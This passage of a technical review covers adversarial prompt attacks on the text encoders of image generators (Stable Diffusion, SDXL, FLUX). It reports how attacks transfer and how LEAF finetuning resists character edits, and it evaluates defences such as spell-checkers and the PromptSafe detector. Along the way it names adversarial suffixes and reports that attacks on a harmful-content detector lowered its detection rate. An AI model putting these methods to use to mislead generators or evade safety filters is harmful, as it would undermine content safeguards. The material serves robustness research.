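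T5 also favours the attacker more than CLIP does in one respect, because every position in its encoder can draw on the whole text, including what comes later. A suffix can therefore change the state at "car" in "a photo of car", which is impossible in CLIP. Llama-type language models, one of which HiDream-I1 uses, process text from left to right, so a suffix leaves the earlier states unchanged, as in CLIP.

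The search would take longer with a larger text encoder. Chen and colleagues count about 4.8 billion parameters in Stable Diffusion 3's T5-XXL encoder, 39 times as many as in CLIP-L. If MMP-Attack's six minutes per suffix grew in proportion to the encoder's size, the same number of rounds would take about four hours. An attacker who can reuse the suffix might accept that, but the search would also need a graphics card with much more memory.

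Some evidence suggests that controlling a language model's output is enough to change what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues describe TWIST, an earlier attack that edits an encoder's weights. It turned a dog into a cat in FLUX.1 by attacking only the language model, T5-XXL. T5-XXL's output can therefore determine the main object that FLUX.1's denoising network produces, even when the other encoder still represents the dog.

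This result leaves open whether a small change to the prompt could do the same. An attacker who edits the weights can make the encoder produce almost any output, but one who edits only the prompt is limited to the outputs the encoder gives to actual text. A language model trained on far more text than CLIP may also recognise a misspelled word or disregard an irrelevant one, which would leave the attacker with fewer useful edits. Settling this would require running a search like QF-Attack or that of Shahgir and colleagues on a frozen language model and counting how many pictures change.

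An attacker who cannot use the encoder can search with the image model itself, which takes much less computation than it used to. SDXL-Turbo, a faster model derived from SDXL, needs one to four denoising steps per picture instead of about 50. Buchnick and colleagues ran their prompt-recovery method on SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.2-klein without using either model's text encoder. On everyday photographs, one version of the search took about 381 seconds per target picture, roughly as long as MMP-Attack takes to find a suffix.

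Their prompts are open descriptions of about 50 words, so the method is not an attack in its present form. An attacker would have to add a rule that keeps the original prompt and limits the changes. But the timing weakens one of the main reasons for searching on the encoder alone, which was to avoid the work of making pictures. Searching on the encoder still has an advantage when a service charges for every picture or watches for unusual series of requests.

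### Does sharing a language model help an attack to transfer?

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred between four models that started from the same language model, Vicuna-7B, but had different vision encoders. One encoder was ordinary CLIP, and another, FARE, was a copy of CLIP retrained to resist altered pictures. The other two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were separately trained robust encoders. For each model, the researchers altered photographs to spoil its captions, then gave the altered photographs to the other three.

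The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO photographs, with pixel changes of up to 8 steps out of 255. A low score means the attack worked.

| Photographs altered to mislead | Model with CLIP | Model with FARE | Model with AdvXL-H | Model with AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| Model with CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| Model with FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
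| Model with AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| Model with AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Photographs that ruined the CLIP model's captions had almost no effect on the other three models, even though the attack had used the language model as well as the vision encoder. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends largely on the vision encoder and that sharing a language model helps little.

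Transfer was clearest from FARE to CLIP, where the score fell from 126.5 to 44.9. FARE began as a copy of CLIP, so a close relationship between encoders can evidently help. But attacks from CLIP to FARE lowered the score by only about 4 points, probably because FARE's training had removed the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit in CLIP. An attack strong enough to mislead FARE without those weaknesses also misleads CLIP.

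Malik and colleagues also report strong transfer between the two AdvXL encoders, but their figures give this little support. Photographs made for one lowered the other's score by about 14%, while photographs made for AdvXL-H caused a larger drop, 18%, in the score of FARE, which belongs to a different family.

The language models in this test were no longer identical because the researchers had trained each one further together with its own vision encoder, so the test is less strict than a comparison of image generators with the same frozen text encoder. The four models also included no pair with the same vision encoder but different language models, which would be the closest equivalent of moving a suffix from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5.

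The result is still relevant to image generators that use a language model as their text encoder. In the models of Malik and colleagues, an altered photograph passes through a vision encoder before reaching the language model, and each vision encoder produces a different output. In an image generator, the language model processes the prompt first. If two generators use the same frozen language model in the same way, an edited prompt produces the same token states in both, as with a shared CLIP encoder.

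## Retraining the text encoder to resist small edits

In their July 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues noted that research on robust image models had concentrated on prompts with several objects and overlooked prompts with small errors, even though users often mistype. Abad Rocamora and colleagues addressed this problem in June 2025 with LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), which retrains CLIP's text encoder so that its output stays nearly the same when someone changes a character or two.

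### New weights that reproduce the old output

Training starts from the ordinary encoder and needs only captions, not images. With $f_{\text{old}}$ for the original encoder, which does not change, and $f_\theta$ for the copy in training, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{S_i'}\ \big\|f_{\text{old}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\|^2 ,$$

where $S_i$ is a caption and $S_i'$ is an edited version of it. The inner part looks for the permitted edit that does the most damage. The outer part then adjusts the weights so that the edited caption gives nearly the vector that the old encoder gave for the clean one.

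Suppose the old encoder represents a caption about a bicycle as $(3,4)$, and a misspelling moves the vector to $(4,3)$. The squared distance between them is $1+1=2$. If training moves the misspelled caption's vector to $(3.2,3.9)$, the squared distance falls to 0.05. Squared distance also depends on the vectors' lengths, while cosine similarity depends only on their directions. For example, $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ have a cosine similarity of 1 but a squared distance of 25.

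Changing a generator's text encoder normally requires retraining the denoising network. LEAF avoids this by using the old encoder's vectors as training targets for the new one. If training worked perfectly, the denoising network would receive the same vectors as before for a clean prompt, and the correctly spelled prompt's vectors for a slightly misspelled one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the idea from FARE, which does the same for CLIP's image encoder.

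In practice the match is approximate. On news sentences, the worst one-character edit the attack found moved the original ViT-L/14 encoder's vector by an average squared distance of 58.4. Retraining reduced this average to 23.6 but also moved the vectors of unedited sentences by 6.8.

LEAF's training objective compares only the pooled embedding, one vector per text, but Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network takes 77 token states as input. Comparing all the states would be awkward because an edit that splits "bicycle" into several tokens shifts every later word to a new position. For image generation, LEAF therefore relies on the token states staying close to their old values, although the objective doesn't train them to.

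Abad Rocamora and colleagues have released retrained versions of four CLIP models, each of which works with the original model's tokenizer. These versions cover the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, but not the T5-XXL encoder in later models.

### Counting edits

LEAF limits the attacker by Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, which is the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The word "bird" is at distance 1 from "birds", "bid" and "bard". Swapping two neighbouring letters, a common typing mistake, counts as two edits, so "bird" is at distance 2 from "brid".

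A program can calculate the distance by working through both texts from the left. Write $S_{2:}$ for the text $S$ without its first character. If the first characters match, they cost nothing and $d(S,S')=d(S_{2:},S'_{2:})$. Otherwise,

$$d(S,S')=1+\min\big\{d(S_{2:},S'_{2:}),\ d(S_{2:},S'),\ d(S,S'_{2:})\big\},$$

where the three options are a replacement, a deletion and an insertion. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. For "car" and "cat", the first two letters match, and replacing "r" with "t" costs 1.

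The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each additional edit allowed. A 40-character caption has 81 places for an edit, so 95 keyboard characters plus deletion give at most 7,776 one-character edits. Two edits allow up to about 62 million combinations.

### An attack fast enough to train against

Training requires a new attack each time a caption comes up, so the attack has to be quick. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, an attack on language models. The number of tests Charmer runs depends on the length of the text, which makes it hard to process many captions at once.

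LEAF's training attack does a fixed amount of work for every caption:

1. It picks 50 positions at random, puts a space in each of them in turn, and keeps the position where the space moves the encoder's output furthest from its target.
2. It tries 50 random characters in that position and keeps the most damaging one.

This takes 100 passes through the encoder, compared with about 2,000 for Charmer on a 40-letter caption. Because the number of passes is fixed, a graphics card can run each step on a batch of 128 captions at once.

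On a small CLIP model, LEAF's attack took 3.2 seconds per batch and the full version of Charmer took 118 seconds. After one round of training, the encoders trained with the two attacks were almost equally robust, with 59.8% accuracy under attack for LEAF and 60.2% for Charmer on a news classification test. The final encoders were trained on 80,000 captions for 30 passes, or 18,750 batches. At the small model's speeds, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and almost 26 days with Charmer.

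Even training on random typing errors makes the encoder more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues simplified the attack used in training to one random character at one random position. Training on these edits raised ViT-L/14's accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, more than half of the 18.7-point gain from training with the full attack.

### When a different picture is the right answer

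A single edit can change a prompt's meaning. In an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where the only constraint was a limit of two edits, the attack changed "grizzly bear" to "grizzly beer", "stop sign" to "shop sign" and "bananas" to "bandanas". The model correctly drew what the new prompts described, so counting these images as successful attacks would exaggerate its weakness.

The rule against creating new English words is meant to exclude such cases. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took it from *Robustness of Generative Adversarial CLIPs* (Chanakya, Harsha and Singh, 2024). Under this rule, the attack produced "!rizzly bear" and "8hree teddy bears" instead. A person can still understand these prompts, so the model has failed if its picture contains no bear.

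The rule depends on a dictionary that has gaps. "Grass" could still become "grads", which the word list did not contain. The published procedure also checks for new words only indirectly, by counting the English words before and after each edit and accepting the edit only if the count falls. Deleting the space in "a blue bird" would pass this test, although "a bluebird" is a different request.

The rule is also stricter than its description in one respect. Because it counts words, every edit has to break up a word. QF-Attack adds characters after the last word, which mostly leaves the count unchanged, so LEAF's image tests hardly cover such suffixes, even short ones.

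The rule also matters for training, because an encoder trained without it has to give "car" and "cat" the same vector, since they are one edit apart. Training ViT-L/14 without the rule gave slightly better accuracy under attack on news (66.3% against 63.2% with the rule), but reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 65.5%, compared with 72.6% with the rule. The vectors for different classes of object had moved closer together, which makes the objects harder to tell apart.

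### Results on news and image search

The main test of the text encoder was news classification. CLIP chose among four categories, such as politics and sport, by comparing each text with one picture per category. Charmer could then change one character, and the rule about new words did not apply. The table gives accuracies for ViT-L/14.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | Unaltered photographs | Unedited news | News with one edit |
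|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| FARE | Original | 74.7% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 63.2% with FARE as the image encoder, though the retrained model still made noticeably more errors on attacked news than on unedited news. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.1 percentage points (3.0 with the original image encoder), because CLIP classifies photographs by comparing them with class names, and LEAF had slightly changed the vectors for those names.

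Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested image search with 1,000 COCO captions. Their targeted attack tried to make each caption's vector resemble that of an unrelated sentence, such as "This is an image of a pyramid." They compared ordinary CLIP with a version whose text and image encoders were both robust. Without an attack, ordinary CLIP ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of captions, and the robust version did so for 48.7%. After two edits, these figures fell to 30.7% and 40.2%, so the robust version's drop was less than half as large.

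### Results on generated pictures

For image generation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and both text encoders of SDXL without changing the denoising networks. As in QF-Attack, the attacker had access only to the text encoders. The attacker also had to follow the rule about new words. The table shows how well the images matched the original COCO captions, measured by CLIP scores from a separate CLIP model.

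| Characters changed | SD 1.5, original encoder | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.315 | 0.310 | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.247 |
| 4 | 0.174 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.225 |

Scores on clean prompts fell very little (top row), which confirms that the encoder can be replaced without retraining the generator. The protection against edits is modest. On SDXL, two edits lowered the original model's score by 0.073. LEAF's score after two edits was 0.025 higher than the original model's, so retraining prevented about a third of the damage. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it prevented about a tenth of the damage from one edit and a quarter of the damage from two.

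On a second caption dataset, Flickr30k, Stable Diffusion 1.5's images matched the caption slightly better with the original encoder than with the LEAF encoder after one edit (0.307 against 0.304). The LEAF encoder did better after two edits, and on SDXL it did better after one.

These scores don't show how much some pictures differed. After two edits to the caption, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its original encoder drew a footballer instead of a bear, and a lizard instead of a woman on skis. With LEAF, the pictures stayed closer to the subject. In the five SDXL examples that Abad Rocamora and colleagues show, all the LEAF pictures resembled the originals, though one had the wrong number of objects.

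The encoder's output improved far more than the pictures did. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity between the vectors of the clean and edited captions after one edit was 0.56 with the original encoder and 0.87 with LEAF, but the CLIP score of the pictures rose by only 0.004. After three edits, LEAF's similarity was 0.60, slightly above the original encoder's after one edit, but its pictures scored 0.226, well below the original encoder's 0.275 after one edit. This is probably because training stabilized the pooled embedding, while the token states of the edited words, which the denoising network also uses, could still change. Measuring the token states directly could settle this.

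### Each encoder faced its own attack

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the search on each encoder's own weights, so the edited captions differ between encoders. For SDXL, for example, the search changed "A stop sign" to "A stop gign" on the original encoders and to "A 3top sign" on LEAF. Testing only with attacks made for the undefended model can make a defence look stronger than it is. The scores in the table instead apply to an attacker who knows about the defence and has a copy of it, which is realistic because the weights are public.

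An attacker who did not know that a service had changed its encoder would search on OpenAI's version instead. That attack would probably do less damage, but the experiments did not include it.

### Suffixes of whole words remain untested

LEAF's main limitation is that Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test it against attacks that add or replace whole tokens, because such edits often change a prompt's meaning. The results are therefore no evidence that LEAF protects against the four- or five-token suffixes that turned cars into birds in earlier experiments. One such suffix, "rwby migration reed mone", adds 25 characters, counting spaces, while the image tests used at most four character edits and training used only one. The rule would also forbid "migration" and "reed" because they are English words.

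Extending the objective to suffixes would not be simple. LEAF teaches the encoder to ignore a changed letter, which is almost always the right behavior. An encoder that learned to ignore four added words would also ignore "in a snowy forest". Training would need a way to tell a suffix that should affect the picture from one that shouldn't.

There are two reasons to expect suffixes to still work. LEAF's objective keeps the new encoder's output close to the old one's for ordinary text, so a suffix made of ordinary words may well have nearly the same effect on both. Searching for tokens may even become easier. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues used PEZ to reconstruct captions from their ViT-L/14 vectors, the average similarity was 0.89 with the original encoder and 0.95 with the retrained one, and the share of words recovered rose from 34.4% to 46.4%. They present this as a sign that the retrained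 encoder is easier to interpret, but it would also help an attacker who searches for tokens that match a target vector.

An easy first test would be to try the existing suffixes for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a copy of the model that uses LEAF's encoder. *RT2I-Bench*, published in 2026, has a larger set of 1,439 prompts that make a wide range of systems produce wrong pictures or ones the attacker chose. Its strongest attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models it tested, so newer models still have the problem.

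*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* independently tested LEAF's larger ViT-H/14 encoder and also found that the protection is specific to small errors. The test compared the results of 190 video search queries before and after each change of wording. LEAF's encoder was among the steadiest when the changes were typing errors or punctuation, but it remained sensitive to paraphrases and to queries cut down to their keywords. EVA02-L14, which had no training against attacks but uses a large language model to process the text, was the steadiest under paraphrasing but did poorly on keywords.

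### Correcting, screening or rewriting the prompt

A service can also deal with suspicious text before it reaches the encoder. The survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes spelling checkers as an early defence against noisy prompts. *ProTIP* (2024) reports a test in which three of them processed 36 prompts with random character errors before the prompts reached Stable Diffusion. All three could make the pictures more reliable, and a program called Autocorrect did best.

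Random errors are much easier to correct than ones chosen by an attacker. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) found that spelling correction stopped attacks on language models only if the attacker obeyed strict rules. Relaxing one rule could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%. Earlier tests had, for example, unrealistically barred the attacker from adding or deleting spaces. A spelling checker would also normally leave a correctly spelled word such as "migration" in place, though it might alter "rwby".

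Another option is to screen prompts for odd strings, for example by measuring their perplexity under a language model. But many ordinary prompts for image models are lists of keywords, which would probably also have high perplexity. Most of the existing evidence is about detectors for harmful content. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes one that uses the text encoder's output. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another in *PromptSafe*. It recognised 99% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, but the figure for harmful prompts fell to 70% when they attacked the detector directly.

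Rewriting the prompt with a language model could also repair "bic)cle", though Yang and colleagues' two successes on DALL-E 3 suggest that this does not stop every attack. Rewriting also gives the user less control over the wording.

### Keeping the encoder private

A developer could instead retrain the encoder and keep it private, so the attacker must search on a different one. Yang and colleagues' suffixes still succeeded in at least half of the pictures when they were found using a different CLIP encoder from the model's, so secrecy would probably weaken such an attack but not stop it.

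Keeping a LEAF encoder private would probably help less, at least against suffixes, because LEAF's training leaves it close to the public encoder. A very different encoder would hide more from an attacker, but the denoising network would need retraining to use its output.

The same dependence on the encoder affects defences. PromptSafe, which Jing and colleagues published in August 2025, adds a learned vector in front of the prompt to steer harmful requests towards harmless pictures. The detector mentioned above gives each prompt a score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the model uses

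$$v'=\gamma\,v^{*},$$

where $v^{*}$ is the learned vector. A harmless prompt should get a score near 0, which leaves its picture almost unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method reduced the share of unsafe pictures in the test from 38.2% to 2.4%.

Jing and colleagues also used the vector from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in other models without retraining it. It worked well in version 1.5, which has the same text encoder, and less well in Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. A learned vector, like an attacker's suffix, therefore carries over best between models that share an encoder, but the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's role. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 also have closely related denoising networks, and Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL use vectors of a different length, so the learned vector doesn't fit them without being adapted. When Jing and colleagues trained a new vector for each of four versions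 of Stable Diffusion, including 2 and 2.1, the defence worked well on all of them.
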